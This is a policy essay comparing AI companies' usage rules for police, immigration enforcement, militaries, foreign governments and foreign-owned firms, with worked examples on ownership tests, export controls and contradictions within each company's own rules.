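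Anthropic's approach suits a supplier that doubts human review. There are good grounds for doubt, since OpenAI itself warns that reviewers may defer to a system's output or lack the time to assess it. But Anthropic's ban also stops a detective from using a model to find that an obvious suspect was in hospital on the night of the crime, if the model then suggests dropping the investigation. OpenAI can distinguish between these cases, but only one application at a time.

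### Google, Amazon and xAI

The other companies say much less about police. Google's prohibited use policy bans tracking people without consent. It also requires human supervision of automated decisions that harm people's rights in high-risk areas, but does not list policing as an example of such an area. Google has been more careful about facial recognition, saying in 2018 that it would not offer a general-purpose service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions.

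In 2025, Amazon's responsible AI policy forbade "unlawful" tracking and identification, so a police force acting within the law would not have broken that rule. Customers also had to assess the risks of decisions affecting fundamental rights, such as those in judicial proceedings, and arrange suitable human oversight. Amazon therefore relies mostly on the law to limit how police use its language models, though it applies a special restriction to police who compare faces.

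xAI's acceptable use policy, in its 2025 wording, told customers to obey the law and respect other people's privacy. It had no separate rule for police, so a department that wanted help choosing suspects would have found little in the text to stop it.

### The contractors who wanted Claude

The Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic began over police work, several months before the Pentagon's ultimatum. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors for federal law enforcement agencies. Two senior officials said anonymously that the company would not make an exception to its limits for tasks including surveillance of US citizens. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE.

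The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its policy selectively for political reasons, and complained that its terms were vague enough to be interpreted broadly. Anthropic had published a ban on official law enforcement applications in June 2024, under the previous president, so it did not invent the rule to obstruct the current one. It is unclear whether it would have refused the same contractors under another administration, because nobody has published the requests or compared them with others that Anthropic accepted.

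The complaint about vagueness was fairer. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington* also found that the rules left room for interpretation. A contractor that sorted tips for the FBI could not easily have known whether it was doing permitted analysis or forbidden surveillance. Anthropic's 2026 list of prohibited decisions is clearer on that point but less favorable to the contractor.

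Anthropic's exceptions for intelligence agencies did not help the contractors, because those covered foreign intelligence and were for government customers.

### Immigration enforcement in 2026

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs ICE and Customs and Border Protection, publishes an inventory of its AI systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 uses in the January edition, 86 of them for law enforcement, mostly at those two agencies. The total had grown by nearly 37 per cent since July 2025, according to FedScoop, and ICE had added 25 uses.

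These numbers cover every kind of AI, from facial recognition to searching phones, so they do not show how many systems use a commercial language model. The inventory has also been incomplete. Lawfare reports that the public inventory listed 23 ICE AI tools in May 2024, while records that campaigners obtained through a lawsuit show ICE was running about 42.

The New York Times reported that in 2024 the Department of Homeland Security ran three pilots worth $5 million with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, covering training for immigration officials, disaster planning, and investigations into child abuse and other crimes. The third pilot was at Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE. President Trump has since ordered that branch to make immigration enforcement its top priority, according to The Intercept (2025), so a supplier that agreed to help find abused children in 2024 could see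 the same customer turn to deportations. A restriction on use would still apply after such a change, but approval of the customer alone would not protect anyone.

The January inventory also includes a Palantir service that sorts and summarises tips sent to ICE. The entry describes its language model only as commercially available. Under Anthropic's current policy, a summary might be acceptable, but a recommendation about which tip to pursue might not be, because it would suggest a decision to investigate. OpenAI would now require approval for either. Because the entry doesn't name the model's developer, an outsider cannot tell which rule applies, if any.

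The same problem arises with other suppliers. The Intercept found that ICE had bought software from Nvidia, the chip maker, but the procurement documents did not show which product it was or what it was for. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren't solely on the streets* (2026) describes private contractors that assist with arrests by searching databases with the help of AI. ICE sends each company as many as 50,000 names a month. If a contractor used Claude to work out where those people live, it would break Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent. Anthropic could act only if it recognised the work from the contractor's traffic.

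The companies' rules treat some immigration work differently from policing. Anthropic classifies "determining immigration, asylum, or citizenship status" as a high-risk recommendation. Claude may therefore advise an official to reject an asylum claim if a qualified person reviews the advice and the applicant learns that AI was involved, but it may not suggest detaining the applicant. Yet the rejection may make detention and deportation possible, and for someone who faces torture at home, it is the more dangerous decision.

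OpenAI lists "migration" separately from "law enforcement" among the areas where high-stakes actions need human review. This separation suggests that an office that only decides visa applications might not need prior approval, while ICE's arrest teams would.

A supplier also has to consider whether the agency obeys the courts that oversee it. Tech Policy Press reports that in early 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. The judge added that ICE had probably violated more orders in January than some agencies had in their entire existence. OpenAI's principles make meaningful oversight a condition of partnership, so that record should weigh heavily against approving any use close to arrests or detention. It is a weaker reason to refuse help with translating forms.

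### Police reports from body-camera audio

Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, introduced Draft One in 2024. The tool transcribes audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to draft a police report from the transcript. The officer then fills in gaps, corrects the text and signs it. At launch, Draft One used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud.

The facial recognition rules don't affect the tool, because it works with sound. Microsoft's code requires appropriate human oversight of applications that may have consequences for someone's legal position, and the officer's signature appears to provide that. The tool also doesn't decide whether to charge anyone. Anthropic's 2024 policy listed "document summarization" among the office tasks that police could use Claude for, and a supplier could describe the draft as a summary.

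Prosecutors use police reports to decide on charges, and officers use them to refresh their memory before they testify. Suppose a driver tells an officer, "I haven't got my licence, it's at home," while a lorry passes. The AI-drafted report says that he refused to produce it, and the officer, who has six more reports to finish, signs it. The model has not suggested any decision, but its mistake makes a forgetful driver look uncooperative. In Heber City, Utah, a drafting tool on trial picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Few people would notice the error about the licence, which is much less obvious.

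Axon also designed Draft One not to keep the original draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in 2025 that this made it impossible to tell which words came from the officer. California responded with a law that requires police to disclose AI use and keep the first draft. Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, had already refused to accept reports written with such tools.

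OpenAI's approval rule seems best suited to this case, because the dangers depend on details that a short public ban cannot easily cover. OpenAI could require departments to keep the first draft and the audio, and could exclude incidents in which an officer used force. But it might not be able to set these conditions, since Axon's supplier was Microsoft. Anthropic's policy probably allows the tool if the draft only records events, but not if it adds that the officer had grounds for an arrest. That distinction is sensible, though it permits the licence example.

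### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social networks without asking the people in them. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and receives matching photographs with links to the pages where they appeared. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the company in 2020 under an Illinois law that requires private companies to get consent before collecting people's biometric data.

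In its May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to permanently stop giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to serve anyone in Illinois, including police, for five years, and to stop giving individual officers free trials without their employers' knowledge. Outside Illinois, it could still sell to police and federal agencies.

Amazon's moratorium lets a shop compare faces but stops a police department from doing so in a criminal investigation. The Clearview settlement generally allows the police use and prevents the shop's. There is a good argument for the settlement's approach, since a stalker with this tool could photograph a woman on a train and learn her name within minutes. Unlike a shop's security guard, a detective also answers to superiors and courts, at least in principle.

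The settlement also reflects what the plaintiffs could win under the Illinois law, so accountability does not fully explain it. The law applies to private entities and exempts government agencies, which gave the ACLU much more leverage over private sales than over police ones. The settlement is therefore poor evidence that police are safer customers than private buyers, and the ACLU itself has long opposed police use of facial recognition.

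Police use of facial recognition has also done serious harm. In 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, after Louisiana investigators relied on a Clearview match. He spent six days in jail. A private buyer who makes the same mistake might wrongly ban someone from a shop, but normally cannot jail them.

In September 2025 ICE signed a contract with Clearview worth roughly $9 million to $10 million, according to *Controversies involving ICE and private businesses*. DHS said it would use the product only to identify child predators and investigate assaults on officers. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the Washington Post found in January 2026 that immigration officers were using facial recognition and other tools to investigate protest networks that included US citizens. The officers may not have used Clearview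 for this, but nothing in the 2022 settlement would stop them, because it restricts who may buy the database and not how buyers use it.

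## Foreign governments and foreign-owned companies

The strictest customer-based restrictions at AI companies are those on foreign customers, because they apply regardless of what the customer wants to do. Under Anthropic's rules, for example, a bakery chain in Singapore with a majority owner in Chengdu may not use Claude at all. When Anthropic announced this ownership rule, it offered no way to apply for an exception. By contrast, an American police department may use Claude for its payroll, even though Anthropic forbids much of the investigative work the department might want help with.

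### Lists of supported countries

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of the countries they serve and exclude all others. *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, names Russia, China, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen as absent from Anthropic's list.

Anthropic gives the same reason, "legal, regulatory, and security risks", for excluding very different countries. The United States embargoes Iran, Cuba and North Korea. China has an AI industry that competes with Anthropic, while Yemen has a civil war and hardly any AI industry. A potential customer in Yemen cannot tell from this reason whether Anthropic considers Yemeni customers dangerous or the market too small to justify the legal work.

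Anthropic's list of supported countries also applied to customers who reached Claude through another company. Its March 2024 terms for Google's cloud limited use to those countries. But the limit depended on where people used the service, so a Chinese group could open an office in Singapore and sign up there.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025, Anthropic formally excluded organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported country, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported countries. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups the rule could affect.

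An Anthropic executive put the cost of barring Chinese-owned entities in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $5 billion, so it was giving up a noticeable but affordable share of its sales.

Several Russian outlets reported a new ban on Claude in November 2026, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared Anthropic's country lists from May and November and found them identical. Anthropic had only restated who is excluded: people in unsupported countries; companies registered there, along with their employees elsewhere; and companies in which people or organisations from those countries hold a controlling stake. Read literally, the rule on employees would bar a programmer who works for a Moscow bank from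 Lisbon from using Claude even for personal tasks, though Anthropic presumably means only work for the bank.

In 2025, the sentence setting the 50 per cent threshold mentioned only companies as owners. Since the clarification, the test has covered majority stakes held by people as well as organisations, and it treats control as a separate ground for exclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). A Singapore firm owned by a businesswoman in Shanghai is therefore clearly excluded. If she moves to Singapore, the firm should qualify, because the test depends on the owner's location, not her nationality.

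CNews' *Мы запрещаем вам всё* (2026), from the Russian trade press, links the clarification to Anthropic's stock market flotation that month. According to the article, Anthropic needed to eliminate revenue from customers who broke its regional policy. That would explain the timing, but the rule was already a year old.

### A Singapore subsidiary with two layers of shareholders

There are at least two ways to calculate indirect ownership, and they can give opposite answers. Anthropic's announcement uses the phrase "directly or indirectly" but doesn't specify which method applies.

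Suppose Lotus, a software firm in Singapore, has three shareholders. Harbour, a Singapore holding company, owns 60 per cent of it. A company in Shenzhen owns 25 per cent, and the founder, who lives in Singapore, owns the remaining 15 per cent. A company in Hangzhou owns 55 per cent of Harbour, and a Japanese pension fund owns the other 45 per cent.

One method multiplies the shares along each chain of ownership and adds the results. The Hangzhou company owns 55 per cent of Harbour, and Harbour owns 60 per cent of Lotus, which gives the Hangzhou company 33 per cent of Lotus. Adding the Shenzhen company's 25 per cent gives 58 per cent, so Lotus is excluded.

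The other method is based on who controls each company in the chain. The Hangzhou company controls Harbour, so all of Harbour's 60 per cent counts as Chinese. Adding the Shenzhen company's stake brings the total to 85 per cent, which again excludes Lotus.

Small changes in the shareholdings make the two methods disagree:

| | Hangzhou company's share of Harbour | Harbour's share of Lotus | Shenzhen company's share of Lotus | Chinese share, by multiplying | Chinese share, by control |
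|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 55% | 60% | 25% | 58% | 85% |
| Founder buys 15 points from Shenzhen | 55% | 60% | 10% | 43% | 70% |
| Pension fund buys 10 points from Hangzhou | 45% | 60% | 25% | 52% | 25% |

If the founder buys more shares, multiplying the ownership stakes would let Lotus in, but the Hangzhou company would still control Harbour, and through it Lotus. Anthropic's separate test of control should therefore exclude Lotus, which makes sense if the worry is that Beijing could give the firm orders.

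If the pension fund buys more shares instead, Chinese companies have a 52 per cent economic interest in Lotus but do not control it, because the Japanese fund controls Harbour and Harbour controls Lotus. A reviewer who reads the rule literally might still exclude Lotus because the Chinese interest exceeds 50 per cent. I think that would be a mistake, since Anthropic justifies the rule by the pressure owners can apply.

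All these results assume that Anthropic adds together the stakes of unrelated Chinese companies. If it instead looked for a single majority owner, Lotus would qualify under the multiplication method even in the original case, where the largest single Chinese interest is 33 per cent. Lotus also has to know who owns Harbour, and a private holding company may not disclose its owners.

### The other American companies

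Lotus would be eligible under OpenAI's contract in every version of the example. Eligibility depends on where the customer and its end users are and whether any of them is on a US restricted list, and Singapore is a supported country.

China had never been on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but many developers there used its models anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed these developers that it would block traffic from unsupported countries from 9 July. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said that nothing had changed for its customers, and it kept offering the models to eligible businesses in China from data centres outside the country. OpenAI's list therefore did not restrict sales by its largest intermediary, whereas Anthropic's rule also covers cloud platforms and resellers, as CNews points out.

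Since November 2026, services have needed OpenAI's approval to pass users directly to its models, and they must also meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI checks the intermediary, while Anthropic also asks who owns the customer.

Google's list of regions where developers can use Gemini omits mainland China and Russia. As of late 2025, neither Google nor Microsoft had published a general ownership test like Anthropic's. A Chinese-owned company outside China that lost access to Claude could therefore still look for a comparable American model.

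Meta's best-known regional exclusion applied to the European Union, a US ally. Its 2025 licence for Llama 4 barred companies based there from using the models that handle images, but did not bar companies based in China. Meta was in a dispute with European regulators at the time, so an exclusion does not always mean that a company considers the country hostile.

### What the law requires

US law requires American companies to refuse some customers. The United States embargoes Cuba, Iran, North Korea and three Russian-occupied areas of Ukraine (Crimea and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk people's republics), with some exceptions, such as certain internet services that help ordinary Iranians communicate. The Treasury Department also publishes lists of sanctioned people and organisations, and American companies may not deal with them anywhere.

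Under the Treasury's own ownership test, a company is sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own 50 per cent or more of it, even if it is not on any list. Anthropic's test requires more than 50 per cent. The Treasury calculates indirect ownership by following each majority-owned company down the chain, like the control method in the Lotus example. Its test covers only ownership, so a sanctioned director who holds no shares does not trigger it.

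Export controls, a separate body of law administered by the Commerce Department, restrict sending certain goods, software and technology abroad or releasing them to foreigners. Access to a model over the internet has usually fallen outside these controls, because the customer receives only the model's answers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the export of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

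In September 2025 the US Commerce Department adopted an ownership test called the affiliates rule. It extended the restrictions on companies on the department's Entity List, and on some other lists, to any business at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. The department suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the department extended it, so suppliers need to check the rule's status before signing a contract. Even when in force, the rule covers only the affiliates of listed companies, while Anthropic's rule covers the subsidiaries of every company in China.

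The government went much further in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

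According to Anthropic, the US officials who ordered it to block foreign access to its top models were worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help in finding software vulnerabilities. They had some reason to act quickly, since a hostile intelligence service could use any flaws it found long after it lost access. But an American criminal could get around the safeguards in the same way, so nationality was a poor guide to the danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality, and called the order disproportionate. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

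Apart from that order, American law does not generally stop an AI company from selling chatbot access to an ordinary Chinese business. Anthropic and OpenAI exclude such businesses mainly by choice.

### Why companies exclude more than the law does

China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Anthropic's main argument is that companies under such laws cannot easily resist, whatever their staff would prefer. An intelligence service could ask even a logistics firm, which may have no secrets worth taking, to run a few queries through its Claude account, and Anthropic would see only what looked like the firm's ordinary use.

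Military use is a related worry. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work, which Meta's licence forbade. This is evidence that Chinese military researchers are interested in American models, but Llama is free to download, so an ownership rule could not have stopped them.

The most concrete concern is that a developer will copy a better model by training its own on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. In June 2026 Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of doing this on a massive scale, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy already forbids all customers from training models on Claude's answers without permission. The ownership rule lets Anthropic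 exclude a company without catching it copying, but Anthropic still has to identify the company's owner. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services after the rule took effect, according to Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026).

Commercial rivalry is also one of Anthropic's stated reasons. It warned that Chinese-controlled firms could use distillation "to compete globally with trusted technology companies" based in the United States and allied countries, which include Anthropic itself. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Amodei had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, so the rule fits a view he already held. The rule also protects his company from cheaper competitors. The revenue Anthropic gave up suggests that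 the policy was not just a way to make money, but doesn't rule out a longer-term commercial motive.

### The people and firms it shuts out

Most customers that a country list excludes would never copy a model or help an army. Excluding Belarus shuts out a student who wants her essay corrected as well as a weapons laboratory in Minsk. A supplier in San Francisco often has no practical way to tell the two apart when accounts are anonymous, which is an argument for excluding the whole country. That argument is less convincing for a well-known hospital or a newspaper in exile, which the supplier could check as OpenAI checks partners under its approval rule.

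Another objection is that the restrictions discriminate by nationality. Anthropic's written rule does not exclude Chinese or Russian citizens who live in supported countries. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), the company checks identity with government documents, and some users say it closed their accounts after they showed a Chinese passport, while others kept access after the same check. One user passed a review on 31 October and lost the account after another review on 12 November. Meduza has reported similar complaints from people with Russian passports.

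These reports come from users, and Anthropic had released no figures by 12 November. It may have had other evidence, such as a connection from inside China. If it closed accounts because of the passport alone, it was enforcing an unwritten rule. A passport can justify asking where someone lives, but a Russian engineer who left for Berlin in 2022 should be able to answer with a rental contract.

Exclusion also gives business to rivals. After OpenAI announced its 2024 block, Chinese suppliers offered the affected developers free usage and help with switching. According to Free Malaysia Today, the absence of ChatGPT and similar products has spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. It is hard to tell how much, because China's government wanted a domestic industry anyway and its rules for public chatbots would have made it difficult for OpenAI to operate there. The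 effect is easier to see outside China. For example, a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that loses Claude and builds its products on a Chinese model may not switch back, in which case its Malaysian customers will use the Chinese model too.

### Governments as partners

The same companies also seek many foreign governments as customers. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services. OpenAI presented it as a way to spread "democratic AI", but the first project was in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI has since announced projects with partners in Norway, Britain and Germany.

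That project, Stargate UAE, is a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. Its builder, G42, is an Emirati technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. The other American companies have Gulf partners too. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. Amazon and xAI have both announced data centre projects with Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and Google is building an AI hub with the fund itself.

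The American government has encouraged these deals. Supporters argue that the Gulf states will buy advanced AI from someone, and that American suppliers can attach conditions that Chinese ones would not. The government also has some control because the data centres need licences for American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Licences can help keep the chips out of Chinese hands, but they do much less to protect Emirati dissidents.

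Anthropic was more reluctant. In 2024, when the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published an internal memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was not thrilled about it, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the region had at least $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it.

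Amodei thought building data centres in the Gulf was more dangerous than taking the money, because it would put the computing power itself within an authoritarian government's reach. He also conceded that investors who might fund the next round gain some soft power. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic's next funding round, which closed two days before the company announced its ownership rule. The investment is compatible with the rule because a small stake is far below the 50 per cent threshold, but Amodei acknowledged in the memo that an owner can have influence with much less than that.

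### The UAE under each company's test

The UAE holds no competitive national elections, restricts the press and has kept the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor in prison since 2017. It is also a close security partner of the United States. A company that serves the UAE but refuses China needs a criterion that distinguishes the two countries.

OpenAI has the most explicit principles for serving foreign governments, though they cover only national security and law enforcement. The UAE does well on strategic alignment, which OpenAI does not treat as decisive, but badly on individual rights and oversight. A tool that helps the UAE's state security service analyse messages should fail, because no independent court or parliament could stop the service from using it on human rights activists like Ahmed Mansoor. Software that protects an Emirati power station from hackers could pass. The principles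 do not cover ChatGPT for a health ministry or, apparently, a data centre, although a data centre may affect the balance of power more than any of these other uses.

Anthropic says it excludes Chinese-controlled companies because an authoritarian government could compel them to help its intelligence services. The same reasoning would exclude G42, since its chairman oversees the UAE's national security and the government would hardly need to compel the company. But G42 is eligible under the ownership rule because the UAE is on Anthropic's list. The difference must be that Anthropic also describes China as "adversarial". The clause on tailored government terms does not explain the difference, because it sets no test of democracy or alliance.

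Microsoft made its conditions part of the G42 deal, in which the two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. These conditions address the risk that technology will leak to Beijing, but barely cover how the UAE treats its own residents. Microsoft can also act on a customer's conduct, as it did in 2025 when it cut off an Israeli military unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians. Google has no separate test for governments and applies its general weighing of benefits and risks, so the UAE's lack of elections would matter only if it made harm more likely.

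In practice, a state's relations with Washington explain its treatment by AI companies better than its form of government does. Few observers consider Rwanda a democracy, for example, but in February 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement with its government to use Claude in health and education. I think that agreement is defensible, because a tool for nurses gives a government little new power over its critics. The same argument would support serving a clinic in Yemen or Belarus, unless sanctions forbid it or the companies can show that an adversary would gain access.

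### Chinese developers' terms

Chinese developers have mostly been more open to foreign customers, partly because they release so many models for anyone to download. Some of their early licences restricted military use. The 2023 licence for ChatGLM-6B, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, forbade commercial, military and illegal uses, and any use that might undermine China's national security and unity. DeepSeek's licence for the original version of its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". These restrictions were based on use, so they applied to the Chinese army as much as to the American one.

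Later releases dropped these restrictions on use. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use the product for any purpose. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under the similarly permissive Apache licence. Neither licence restricts use based on where users live, who owns them or whether they belong to an army.

Tencent is an exception because its licences for several Hunyuan models exclude the European Union, Britain and South Korea, probably to avoid regulations there. Meta did much the same with Llama 4. American users may download the Hunyuan models.

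Developers that release models under these permissive licences also have no contractual grounds to object to military use. In 2025 Reuters found Chinese military procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek's models. The MIT licence would also allow the Pentagon to use them, though several governments, including Australia's and Taiwan's, have barred DeepSeek from official devices.

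## How consistent the rules are

The rules can be inconsistent in three ways: two companies may respond differently to the same request, one company may publish two documents that contradict each other, or a company may do for some customers what its public policy forbids for everyone. Differences between companies are not necessarily a fault, since a customer refused by one can try another. A company that contradicts itself is harder to excuse, because outsiders cannot tell which text to believe.

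### Six requests to five companies

Suppose five customers want to use an AI model. An American city police department wants to summarise officers' incident reports and to match a still from a shop camera against its mugshots. An army wants to forecast which truck parts its depots will need. A democratic country's intelligence agency wants to translate a foreign arms dealer's intercepted messages as they arrive. The UAE's interior ministry wants help with payroll and staff letters. A Singapore software firm wholly owned by a Chinese company wants code for a restaurant booking app.

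The answers below are based only on public texts, not private contracts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies took effect in November 2026, while Google's dates from December 2024 and Microsoft's code from April 2025. xAI's enterprise terms of May 2026 forbid any use that breaks applicable law, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. "Barred" includes cases where the company could still make an exception.

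| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police incident summaries | Allowed | Approval needed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Police face matching | Barred | Barred | Barred | Unclear | Allowed |
| Army logistics | Allowed | Approval needed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Foreign intelligence translation | Barred | Approval needed | Barred | Barred | Unclear |
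| Office work for an allied autocracy's interior ministry | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Coding by a Chinese-owned subsidiary | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The companies disagree most about face matching and intelligence translation. Three of them refuse face matching for state and local police, but under different rules. Anthropic forbids facial recognition as a kind of tracking. OpenAI forbids facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, which few people in mugshot databases have given. Microsoft's rule names only state and local police, so it is the only one of the three that could accept the FBI.

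Google forbids using biometrics without "legally-required consent", which American police seldom need. It also forbids tracking people without their consent, but running a single photograph through facial recognition is not obviously tracking. Whether xAI allows police to use facial recognition depends on local law, and a few American cities ban it.

Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all forbid monitoring people without their consent, which would rule out translating an arms dealer's wiretapped calls for an intelligence agency. Yet all three have sold to defence or intelligence customers, so their public rules cannot govern those sales. Anthropic can agree tailored government terms, and Google can make exceptions for substantial public benefit. Microsoft's ban on ongoing surveillance has no exception, even for officials under judicial oversight. OpenAI's rule describes its practice best in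 this case, because it requires the agency to apply.

xAI's reliance on the law works badly for espionage. The agency's own law may authorise the interception, but the law of the country where the dealer lives probably forbids it, and "any applicable law" does not settle which one counts.

The interior ministry's payroll is the only case in the table on which all the companies agree. OpenAI is the only company with a published test of democratic governance, and it applies the test to national security and law enforcement uses. Payroll falls outside both categories, even though the ministry may use it to pay the secret police.

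Only Anthropic refuses the Singapore firm. It announced its ownership rule in 2025. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. By contrast, the only prohibited users listed in xAI's consumer *Terms of Service* as of June 2026 are people who break xAI's rules and people it has already removed.

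Under Meta's exemption for American defence agencies, the US Army can use Llama to forecast demand for truck parts, but the Brazilian army cannot. Whether Amazon lets a police department use facial recognition may depend on the product, because its moratorium covers Rekognition, while its 2025 policy on AI services in general forbade only unlawful identification.

### The Stanford comparison and later ones

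*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a Stanford University study, makes a much wider comparison. It covers the usage policies of 30 developers as of April 2024, including those written into licences and terms of service. It lists 127 distinct uses that at least one developer prohibited and records which of them each developer's policy explicitly named.

Of the 30 developers, Anthropic banned 69 kinds of content, OpenAI 46, Meta 44, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, six. Misinformation was among the most common bans, adopted by 26 developers. All 30 banned illegal content, but only seven had a specific rule against weapons-related content and only seven against surveillance, the two subjects Anthropic and the Pentagon later clashed over.

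Klyman also measured how much each pair of policies agreed by calculating the share of the 127 categories that both prohibit or both leave out. Anthropic's share was below 60% with each of the other developers whose models Amazon's cloud offered, including Amazon itself.

That measure counts two policies as agreeing on a use when neither mentions it. The Technology Innovation Institute listed six banned uses and another developer, Together, listed seven. They cannot differ on more than 13 categories, so they would score at least 0.90 even if they had no ban in common. Anthropic's list is much longer and must differ from the institute's on at least 63 categories, which limits their score to about 0.50 even if Anthropic's list includes all six of the institute's bans. Anthropic's low scores therefore partly reflect the length of its policy.

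Klyman also found some rules about customers. Sixteen of the 30 developers forbade using their models to build a competing service. Alibaba's licence for Qwen-VL, one of its early models, listed no forbidden uses but restricted companies with more than 100 million users.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as of November 2025. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had rules against developing weapons or rules in the category covering surveillance, censorship and law enforcement. Anthropic had rules in all 15 of the study's categories, but the researchers took the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings, so those two companies were bound to cover most of them.

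Recording only a yes or no for each category also leaves out some important clauses. Davidson and colleagues give Google no mark for surveillance, though they mention its single clause on tracking, which determines the answer to the intelligence request above. They also give xAI no mark for weapons, although its *Acceptable Use Policy* of January 2025 forbade developing biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction. The policy had no similar ban on conventional weapons, which matter more to most armies.

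*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) assesses whether developers disclose who can and cannot use a model, and for what, on each of the model's five main distribution channels. It does not assess the rules themselves. Comparing channels is better than comparing companies, because the same model can come with different rules from different sellers.

### Contradictions within one company

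OpenAI says in its principles that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed", but its list of things for which customers "cannot use our services" includes weapons development, procurement and use, and OpenAI specifies that this covers conventional weapons. The list also includes national security purposes "without our review and approval". The weapons entry has no such qualification, which suggests that OpenAI can approve intelligence work but not weapons work.

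The two texts are consistent because OpenAI can make exceptions for named partners, but the ban sounds absolute. OpenAI could fix this by adding the words about review and approval to the entry on weapons.

The rules on human review have a similar problem. The usage policy forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review. These actions include any step that materially affects a person's safety, and the policy's examples include national security. But under OpenAI's principles, appropriate human judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". If a drone attacks any radar that matches an officer's instructions, nobody reviews each strike. The drone therefore seems to break the usage policy, although it may satisfy the principles. OpenAI could answer that the officer reviewed the strikes in advance by setting the limits, but that stretches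 the ordinary meaning of "review".

Anthropic writes that the prohibitions in its usage policy do not categorically exclude any industry or line of business. Its ownership rule excludes Chinese-owned companies, even if they only want to write a booking app. Strictly speaking, the two do not conflict, because Chinese-owned firms are not an industry and the ownership rule belongs to a separate policy on supported regions. But the usage policy, which Anthropic says focuses on how people use its products, also forbids anyone to obtain or provide access in breach of the regions policy. A reseller that signs up a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore therefore breaks the usage policy, whatever the firm does with Claude.

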